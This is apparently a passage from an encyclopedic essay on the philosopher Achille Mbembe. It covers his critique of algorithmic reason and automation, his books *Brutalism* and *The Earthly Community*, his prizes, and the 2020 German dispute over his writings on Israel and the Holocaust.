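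In a 2024 lecture he tried to combine the two ideas. Under slavery, he said, Black life had been "both indispensable and expendable", because owners needed it and wore it out. Something similar could be true of users on a platform that needs millions of them but places little value on any one. It is not true of people the economy never needed, who worried him most in 2018.

### The case against algorithmic reason

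What "truly frightens me", Mbembe told Nilsen, was the confusion of knowledge with data. He was attacking algorithmic reason, the idea that reasoning is nothing more than processing data by rules. His argument has five main premises:

1. Institutions increasingly treat reason as the processing of information by machines.
2. They come to believe that whatever a computer cannot process does not exist, or does not count.
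3. Life is an open and chaotic system, so it is more than a computable object.
4. Even when the mathematics is correct, people still have to work out what it means for living beings.
5. Whoever draws the line between the calculable and the incalculable also decides who is worth something and who is dispensable.

He concluded that computation cannot replace knowledge, and that universities should also study what computation cannot capture. He added, "I am not against calculation or mathematics."

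The second premise is too strong as he states it. Few scientists would say that nothing exists unless a computer can process it. But officials and managers often ignore what they do not measure. His unemployed South Africans are a good example, because their work would be useful but does not appear in any company's accounts.

The premise about chaos has a more serious problem, because a chaotic system can follow a very simple rule. One such rule repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). An error in the starting number doubles on average at each step, so after about 33 steps an error of one part in ten billion is nearly as large as the whole range of possible values, and the forecast is worthless. Yet each step is easy arithmetic, and a computer given the exact starting number could in principle work out any later value.

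Incomputability is a much stricter idea. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Chaos, by contrast, makes forecasts fail because forecasters cannot measure the starting point perfectly. If life is an "open system", outside events also keep interfering, but this too is a matter of missing information. Mbembe has good reason to distrust anyone who claims to predict a person's life from data. He has not shown that life is incomputable, a claim he repeated in almost the same words in 2024.

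The fourth premise is the best part of his case. A program can work out the cheapest way to keep refugees out of a country or the cheapest way to house them, but someone has to tell it which to do. It could also suggest a goal, but people would then have to decide whether to accept the standard used to choose it. Human choices may also come from brain processes that a computer might one day model, but even a perfect model would only predict what people will choose, and those choices could still be wrong.

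Mbembe ended this part of the interview with three questions for what he called a planetary curriculum, one that treats the Earth as a home humans share with other beings. He asked what remains of the human subject when machines do the work of reason, and who will set the boundary between what can and cannot be calculated. He also asked whether people could turn the new tools into "instruments of liberation" by inventing other ways of measuring. He therefore objects mainly to the purposes of calculation and to the people who set them.

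### *Brutalism*

Mbembe developed this into a general account of power in *Brutalisme* (2020), published in English as *Brutalism* in 2024. The title comes from the architectural style known for its raw concrete. He told Confavreux that architects force a material into a form they hope will last, and that this involves planned destruction. Brutalism in his sense is a programme that reduces everything to objects and matter open to calculation. It treats human bodies, like concrete, as material to press into shape.

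Much of this force takes familiar forms, such as the camps that hold migrants. But he thought that domination now also worked through surveillance and by wearing down people's ability to criticise. In his view, capital was extending towards cells and neurons, and everything human had acquired a "digital double".

He insisted that all this was "planned and calculated" but did not name a planner. Border police, advertisers and mining companies have different aims and may never deal with one another. The word describes what their methods have in common, but shared methods do not make them parts of one programme.

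The book is also about the difference between a person and a thing. Mbembe said that most of the great struggles for freedom were based on the idea that nobody may treat a human being as an object or a tool. He thinks this distinction is fading, and that many people now regard a human being as a product of technology, whose desires others can predict and whose behaviour they can fix. Some also want to become more like their devices. In 2015, he had already asked what emancipation could mean if people wanted the attributes of objects.

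In response, he looked at African and Amerindian traditions that Westerners had dismissed as "animist". These traditions never separated people from objects so sharply, and he thought they could make the relationship between the two less alarming.

Mbembe condemns companies for treating people as things, yet he recommends traditions that mix the two. His remarks to Nilsen about African objects in European museums suggest how these positions can be reconciled. In the precolonial thought he describes, anyone who deliberately harmed the "vital force" of a person or another being had to repair the harm. People who thought this way had duties to other beings as well as to humans, whereas the programme he calls brutalism removes even duties owed to humans.

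He warned that going back to animism was risky at a time when "reason finds itself under siege", and argued that people should criticise reason without going to war against it. He had told Nilsen much the same, adding that democracy could not survive without reason and that some activists put too much faith in personal experience. In 2015 he had presented old African ideas as a natural match for the internet, but now he wanted people to use them critically, partly to resist what companies were doing with the internet.

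### The Earthly Community

Those ideas became central to *La communauté terrestre* (2023). Mbembe used the same title, "The Earthly Community", for his Holberg lecture in Bergen on 5 June 2024. Mbembe (2024) traced these ideas to his childhood in Cameroon, where he attended ceremonies and listened to elders. People there took it for granted that every living being comes into existence through its relations with others. A powerful person was someone who knew how to combine the forces of plants, animals, soils and objects.

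He thought this had become useful again because machines now surround everyone, and some objects are "vested with intentions". In his view, humans were about to "outsource to information machines" most of the faculties that reason was supposed to embody. At the same time, he said, governments and armed groups were testing ways of killing on migrants, refugees and stateless people.

In the lecture, he turned his 2018 question about instruments of liberation into a goal. A new "earth ethics" would use calculation to free people and find different ways to count and measure. It would also need a fuller kind of democracy, which he described as "a community of life".

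He did not say what the new measures would be, but his South African example suggests one. A government could count the work that a country needs and the people able to do it, whether or not an employer would pay for it. This would use ordinary arithmetic for a new purpose, which would fit his argument that people have to choose what calculation is for.

### French and "total automation"

In his most recent essay, *The French Language in the Era of Total Automation* (Mbembe, 2026), Mbembe turned to language. The magazine *Le Grand Continent* published the original, *La langue française à l'ère de l'automatisation intégrale*, in October, and the journal *Critical Inquiry* posted the English translation on its blog on 7 December.

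Mbembe starts with a 1539 decree in which François I ordered officials to write legal documents in a French so clear that nobody would need to interpret it. He points out that the decree could not spread French overseas, though the French like to trace the spread of their language to it. Sailors, traders, teachers and missionaries took the language abroad, and in Africa it came with military conquest.

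Africans in turn "conquered" French. They worked out what they could gain from it and changed it as they used it, much as the people in his first big book had used colonial posts for their own ends. He now considers French an African language. Local languages survived the encounter, which he thinks enriched both sides.

This is why he expects creolisation more than multilingualism. In a multilingual society, people use several languages side by side, whereas in creolisation the languages mix and produce new forms. He believes African languages are strong enough to keep changing French, which has already proved easy to change.

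AI is the first of three developments that he thinks will affect this future. He says that Big Tech wants to automate the whole of existence, replacing social institutions with connected devices, services and apps. Language is part of the project. Google Translate and DeepL offer free translation, and ChatGPT works as a personal tutor that corrects mistakes and suggests things to write about. Such tools influence which language skills people acquire and the future of the dominant languages. He writes that it has never been so easy to produce text in a foreign language, but that the multilingualism these companies offer does not sustain people's relation to the world.

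His history gives some reason to expect that Africans will adapt these tools to their own uses too. But creolisation happens when people have to deal with one another's languages, and machine translation lets them avoid doing so. A colonial teacher heard pupils' French only at school, while a chatbot can correct every message a person writes and steer them back to the standard form. It could equally learn to write the mixed French of Abidjan or Douala, if the companies that train it stop counting that as a mistake.

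## Prizes and the German dispute over his views on Israel

German juries gave Mbembe three prizes between 2015 and 2018. In 2020 a German government commissioner tried to stop him from opening a festival because of what he had written about Israel and the Holocaust.

### Three German prizes

In 2015 Mbembe won the Geschwister-Scholl-Preis, worth 10,000 euros, for *Critique of Black Reason*. The prize honours Hans and Sophie Scholl, members of the anti-Nazi resistance group White Rose. In 2018 he received the Ernst Bloch Prize from the city of Ludwigshafen, which called him "one of the most important thinkers on the African continent" (Peschel, 2020, *Why Achille Mbembe was accused of anti-Semitism*). The award recognised his deep influence on critical theory, according to Hume's *Achille Mbembe wins the Ernst Bloch prize 2018*. Earlier winners include the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and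 Seyla Benhabib.

In 2018 Mbembe also won the Gerda Henkel Prize, worth 100,000 euros. Lisa Maskell set up the Gerda Henkel Foundation in Düsseldorf in 1976 in memory of her mother, and it mainly supports historical research. Every two years it gives the prize to a scholar who has done outstanding work and seems likely to do more. According to the foundation's *Prof. Dr. Achille Mbembe erhält den Gerda Henkel Preis 2018* (2018), the prize drew 134 nominations from 36 countries, and the trustees unanimously followed the jury's recommendation.

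The jury praised Mbembe for combining history, political analysis and philosophy in his own way, and noted that he was one of the few leading postcolonial theorists who both came from Africa and worked there. It called his ideas about Africa's place in the world "both controversial and unsettling" (translated in DW's *'Africa the lab'*, 2018). The jury said he drew attention to "Africa the Lab" and to links between colonialism, racism and capitalism that Germans still needed to discuss properly. It did not explain "Africa the Lab", which probably meant that Africa was a source of new ideas as well as a place for others to study.

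At the ceremony in Düsseldorf on 8 October 2018, Michelle Müntefering gave the speech in his honour, *Citation read by Michelle Müntefering, Minister of State for International Cultural Policy* (2018). She said that he embodied "the values and spirit of the Enlightenment" and quoted his call to continue the Enlightenment project. In her account, he criticised Europe because its colonisers had trampled on the universal values that its philosophers proclaimed. She compared his idea of a single shared world to the global responsibility that the former chancellor Willy Brandt had called for.

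Mbembe had often worked with Müntefering's ministry, the Foreign Office, and with the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute abroad. She called him "a friend in spirit". The Federal Agency for Civic Education was distributing *Critique of Black Reason*, and for weeks that September it had warned customers of delays caused by heavy demand for books.

### The address on African objects

Mbembe's acceptance speech, *Reflections on African Objects and Restitution in the Twenty-First Century* (2018), was about the African works in Western museums and whether Europeans should give them back. A Brazilian journal later published it as *Sobre a restituição de artefatos africanos conservados nos museus do Ocidente*.

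Mbembe said that opponents of returning African objects held in European museums usually relied on legalism or paternalism. Legalists argued that having made an object did not prove ownership, and that European property law did not allow museums to give it up. They treated the objects as if traders had bought them from equals on a free market. Paternalists argued that African museums lacked the money and skills to look after the objects. Mbembe answered that both positions let the winner of a war keep what it had looted and then write the law.

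However, he did not think returning the objects would settle the debt. People had used many of them in rituals, and much of the knowledge of how to make and use them had disappeared. Collectors had also stripped masks of their feathers, quills and robes, which mattered as much to their meaning as the carved wood. He asked whether Africans should refuse the objects, leaving Europe to live with the evidence of its crime.

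Mbembe concluded that Europeans were obliged to return the objects and to admit what they had done. Without that admission, they could return the objects, declare the matter closed and deny Africans the right to remind them of it. He acknowledged that collectors had acquired some of the objects without force.

Müntefering had stressed another side of Mbembe's thinking. At a conference in Hamburg earlier that year, Mbembe had asked whether people wanted a world in which everyone and everything had to go home, and had suggested sharing as well as restitution. A museum could use that as an excuse to keep what it has. Mbembe ruled this out in an article for *Le Monde*, published in English by boasblogs as *The truth is that Europe has taken something from us* (2018). The article defended a report on French collections by the art historian Bénédicte Savoy and Felwine Sarr, Mbembe's partner in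 the Ateliers de la pensée. It called restitution "the beginning of a new system of circulation", so Africans would get the objects back first and could then share them as owners.

### The Ruhrtriennale invitation

In May 2019 the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, passed a resolution condemning Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS), a pro-Palestinian campaign to isolate Israel, as antisemitic. The resolution urged the German states to deny public money to events and people that supported BDS. It was not a law, but North Rhine-Westphalia had already made a similar decision in 2018. That state funds the Ruhrtriennale, a large arts festival in the Ruhr region.

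Stefanie Carp, the festival's artistic director, invited Mbembe to give the opening speech on 14 August 2020. The speech, titled "Reflections on Planetary Living", was to be about repairing and sharing the planet, according to Marthaler and Carp in *Statements by Christoph Marthaler, Stefanie Carp and artists of the festival*. Carp had already drawn criticism in 2018 for inviting Young Fathers, a Scottish band that supported BDS.

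In late March 2020, Lorenz Deutsch, a Free Democrat in the state parliament, asked her in an open letter to withdraw the invitation. He called Mbembe an example of how BDS supporters demonise Israel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German politician urges festival to disinvite BDS academic*.

Felix Klein, the federal commissioner for Jewish life and the fight against antisemitism, joined the dispute in mid-April. He said a publicly funded festival should choose a speaker who had not already drawn attention for relativizing the Holocaust, which in German debate means making it seem less terrible by comparing it with other crimes. He also said that Mbembe had questioned Israel's right to exist.

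Reports differ on Klein's third complaint. In the German version in Jungle World, he objected that Mbembe had equated apartheid with Israel's political system. In The Algemeiner's *German Jewish Group Slams Festival Invite to Prominent Academic Accused of Antisemitism*, he objected to a comparison between apartheid and the Holocaust. People often confused these two very different charges in the argument that followed.

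The state's culture minister called a special meeting of the festival's supervisory board to question Carp. According to a Ruhrtriennale statement (2020), the board cancelled the whole festival on 22 April because of the coronavirus pandemic, a decision Carp thought came far too early. Some accounts say the organisers had withdrawn Mbembe's invitation. But Manfred Gerstenfeld, one of his harshest critics, wrote in the BESA Center's *Whitewashing Achille Mbembe's Antisemitism* (2020) that the cancellation spared the board having to decide.

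### What he had written and signed

Much of the dispute was about Mbembe's essay *The Society of Enmity* (2016), also part of *Necropolitics*. In it he described Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory as a "laboratory" for methods of control and separation that other governments were adopting. He said the checkpoints, curfews and demolitions recalled apartheid, but apartheid did not fully explain them. He thought Israel's methods had much worse effects on Palestinians than apartheid had on its victims, partly because of their advanced technology, and wrote of a "fanatical policy of destruction".

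Some paragraphs later, Mbembe calls apartheid and "the destruction of Jews in Europe" two "emblematic manifestations" of a fantasy of separation. He adds that the Holocaust took place "in an extreme fashion and within a quite different setting".

He was blunter in his foreword to *Apartheid Israel* (2015), a collection of essays by scholars of Africa. He called the occupation a "moral scandal" and accused those responsible of "carnage, destruction, incremental extermination". In a passage that Haymarket Books reprints on its page for the book, he concluded that "the time has come for global isolation".

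He had also signed petitions for an academic boycott in 2010 and 2015. The 2010 petition called on the University of Johannesburg to end its relationship with Ben-Gurion University of the Negev because of the Israeli university's support for the military and the occupation. More than 200 academics from 22 South African institutions had signed by late September, according to Right to Education's *South African academics support the call for UJ to terminate relationship* (2010). Archbishop Desmond Tutu also supported it.

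In 2018 Mbembe threatened to withdraw from a conference at Stellenbosch University because the speakers included Shifra Sagy, a psychologist at Ben-Gurion University. The organisers then disinvited her.

In May 2020, after Klein had made his accusation, the historian Thomas Weber drew attention to another text by Mbembe, a travelogue published in 1992 as "Israel, the Jews and Us". In it, according to Gerstenfeld, Mbembe presented the Holocaust as an event in the history of colonialism, called the God of the Jews a God of vengeance and wrote that Israel was "taking the place of the murderers".

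### Comparison and equation

Deutsch argued that Mbembe's comparison relativized the Holocaust and put today's Jews in a position similar to that of the Nazis, as The German Times' *Discriminating minds* explains. A reader could get that impression because the essay compares the occupation with apartheid, and then apartheid with the Holocaust. But Mbembe never equates the Palestinians' situation with the Nazi murder of the Jews, as openDemocracy's *Achille Mbembe and the fantasy of separation* points out.

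*The Mbembe Affair* (2020), a post on the blog Holocaust Controversies, examines the relevant pages of *Necropolitics*. It notes that Mbembe distinguishes concentration camps from extermination camps, and that other historians have studied the Holocaust alongside colonialism. Aleida Assmann, a leading German scholar of memory, argued more generally that historians always need comparisons and that comparing two things does not equate them.

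Mbembe had argued that Israel's treatment of the Palestinians was worse than apartheid, but some critics misstated his claim. Josef Schuster, president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, said Mbembe had disqualified himself by arguing that this treatment was worse than the Holocaust, according to The Jerusalem Post's *50000 scholar NGO slams antisemitic BDS prof supports German rep*.

A better objection is that "separation" describes the Holocaust poorly. Mbembe himself says that white South Africans could not have survived complete separation from the people they oppressed. The Nazis set out to kill the Jews, even those whose labour they could have used. By treating both apartheid and the Holocaust as forms of separation, he obscures the main difference between them. This is a weakness in his theory, like the excessive breadth of "necropolitics", but he did not deny the Holocaust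 or make light of it.

The travelogue is harder to defend. Writing that Israel is taking the murderers' place goes beyond comparing political systems and casts a nation of survivors and their descendants as perpetrators. That is close to what Deutsch thought he had found in the 2016 essay. The London Review of Books later blamed the affair on "a wilful misreading" of that essay, which is roughly right about the essay but does not address the older travelogue.

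In an interview with Aguigah (2020), *The conviction and conscience of Achille Mbembe*, Mbembe described the Holocaust very differently, calling it "so unique and so astounding" that it compromised humanity as a whole. He said he had always responded to it with silence, meditation and prayer, and had learned this partly from the Jewish philosopher Franz Rosenzweig. He had also read the poems of Léopold Sédar Senghor, who spent 19 months as a prisoner of war in a Nazi camp. He said that studying colonialism did not mean relativizing the Holocaust.

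### Israel's legitimacy and the boycott

Klein's claim that Mbembe denied Israel's right to exist is weaker. In a May interview with *Die Zeit*, Klein cited the 2015 foreword and said that Mbembe's writings demonised Israel, applied a double standard to it and questioned its legitimacy. But Mbembe wrote in the foreword that "Israel is entitled to live in peace" and proposed a confederation with the Palestinians that recognised "reciprocal residency, if not citizenship". Israelis may have good reasons to reject that plan, but it assumes that Israel continues to exist. Mbembe told Aguigah that it would never occur to him to contest Israel's right to exist.

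The tone of the foreword exposed him to further criticism. He mocked Israel's foreign supporters, "starting with the United States of America", as "international Pharisees". The Pharisees were an ancient Jewish group whose name Christians have long used as an insult. Even Holocaust Controversies, which cleared him of antisemitism, said he could have phrased it better.

He also told Aguigah that he had "no relationship whatsoever with BDS" and belonged to no political organisation. He said that South African scholars had drafted the 2010 petition and that he had signed it as a matter of conscience. He may have had no formal ties to BDS, but his answer understates how much he agreed with the movement. He had called for Israel's isolation and backed an academic boycott, and Klein said that the proceeds of *Apartheid Israel* went to a BDS group.

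Mbembe said he refused to work with institutions or individuals involved in human rights violations in the occupied territories. Sagy's case does not fit that rule easily. The 2010 petitioners had accused her university of supporting the occupation, but Gerstenfeld's account mentions no accusation against her personally. If her employer was the reason, Mbembe's boycott included people who had done nothing wrong themselves. Her case is the critics' strongest evidence about his conduct. It shows unfairness to an Israeli academic but does not prove hostility to Jews.

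### The commissioner's role

On 30 April, 37 Jewish scholars and artists from Israel and elsewhere asked the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, to replace Klein. Many of them specialised in antisemitism or the Holocaust. In their letter, available from the Kathrada Foundation (2020), they said that Klein had relied on other people's selective readings without studying Mbembe's work. They disagreed among themselves about BDS but thought that Klein, as a government official, should not have joined the attack. They accused him of harming academic freedom and the fight against "real antisemitism".

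Nearly 400 scholars also supported Mbembe by pledging not to serve on German prize juries or hiring committees that excluded candidates for supporting non-violent campaigns such as BDS, according to Junge Welt's *Neue Unterstützung* (2020). More than 700 African scholars and artists wrote to Chancellor Angela Merkel and the German president. Lea Rosh defended Klein in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, opposing his removal and calling him "our guardian", as listed in Deutsche Afrika Stiftung's *Sonderpressespiegel Antisemitismus und Antikolonialismus* (2020).

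Klein's job was to speak out about antisemitism, and Mbembe had no right to a publicly funded platform, but Klein could have criticised Mbembe's views without asking the festival to drop him. Because Klein spoke for the federal government and the festival depended on public money, Carp could not treat his view as just another opinion. Klein should at least have read the texts closely and produced his evidence before calling for Mbembe's removal. The German Times says he offered no evidence for his claim about Israel's right to exist.

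Mbembe had himself put pressure on organisers in Sagy's case. He could only threaten to stay away, whereas Klein had the authority of the state. Even so, anyone who defended Mbembe on the principle that scholars should hear one another also had reason to object to Sagy's exclusion.

Mbembe did not always answer carefully. He told Aguigah that his accusers "saw a 'Negro'" and had not read his work. In an article that May, he wrote that people had asked him whether Deutsch had links to neo-Nazis, and added that he knew nothing about it. This spread a damaging suspicion without evidence, which he complained others had done to him.

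*Ich sehe was, was Du nicht siehst* (Biskamp 2020) argues that almost everyone rejects both antisemitism and racism in the abstract, but that opponents of each accuse one another in actual cases. In December 2020 a group of German cultural institutions tried to take a position between the two camps in e-flux's *Statement by German cultural institutions on the parliamentary BDS resolution*. They rejected the boycott of Israel but objected to how officials were using the resolution, and cited Mbembe's case as an example of harmful exclusion. Klein was still commissioner in 2025.

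### The Holberg Prize and the Spinozalens

The dispute did not stop Mbembe from winning major prizes. He was named laureate of the Holberg Prize (2024) on 14 March 2024 and received the prize, worth 6 million Norwegian kroner (about 550,000 euros), at the University of Bergen on 6 June. The Norwegian parliament established this annual prize in 2003 for research in the humanities, social sciences, law and theology. Earlier winners include Habermas and Paul Gilroy, whose approach to race Mbembe partly shares.

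The Holberg Prize committee praised him for going beyond a narrow idea of decolonization to one that included all human beings. Its citation also listed his recent interests as the nature of late Eurocentrism, the effects of the Anthropocene (the period in which humans have transformed the Earth) and "the implications of Artificial Intelligence for humans". The Gerda Henkel jury had not mentioned his interest in technology in 2018.

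Mbembe also belongs to two learned societies, the British Academy and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He has honorary doctorates from Paris 8 University, the Catholic University of Louvain and the University of Bergen.

In November 2025, Mbembe received the Spinozalens, a Dutch prize whose theme that year was "future-proof solidarity", at the Kunstmuseum in The Hague. The jury named digitalization among his subjects, along with neocolonialism, climate change and racism. It said he wrote about them "with barely contained anger", but it also found hope in his work, drawn from African traditions about how people should live with one another, other living beings and the planet.
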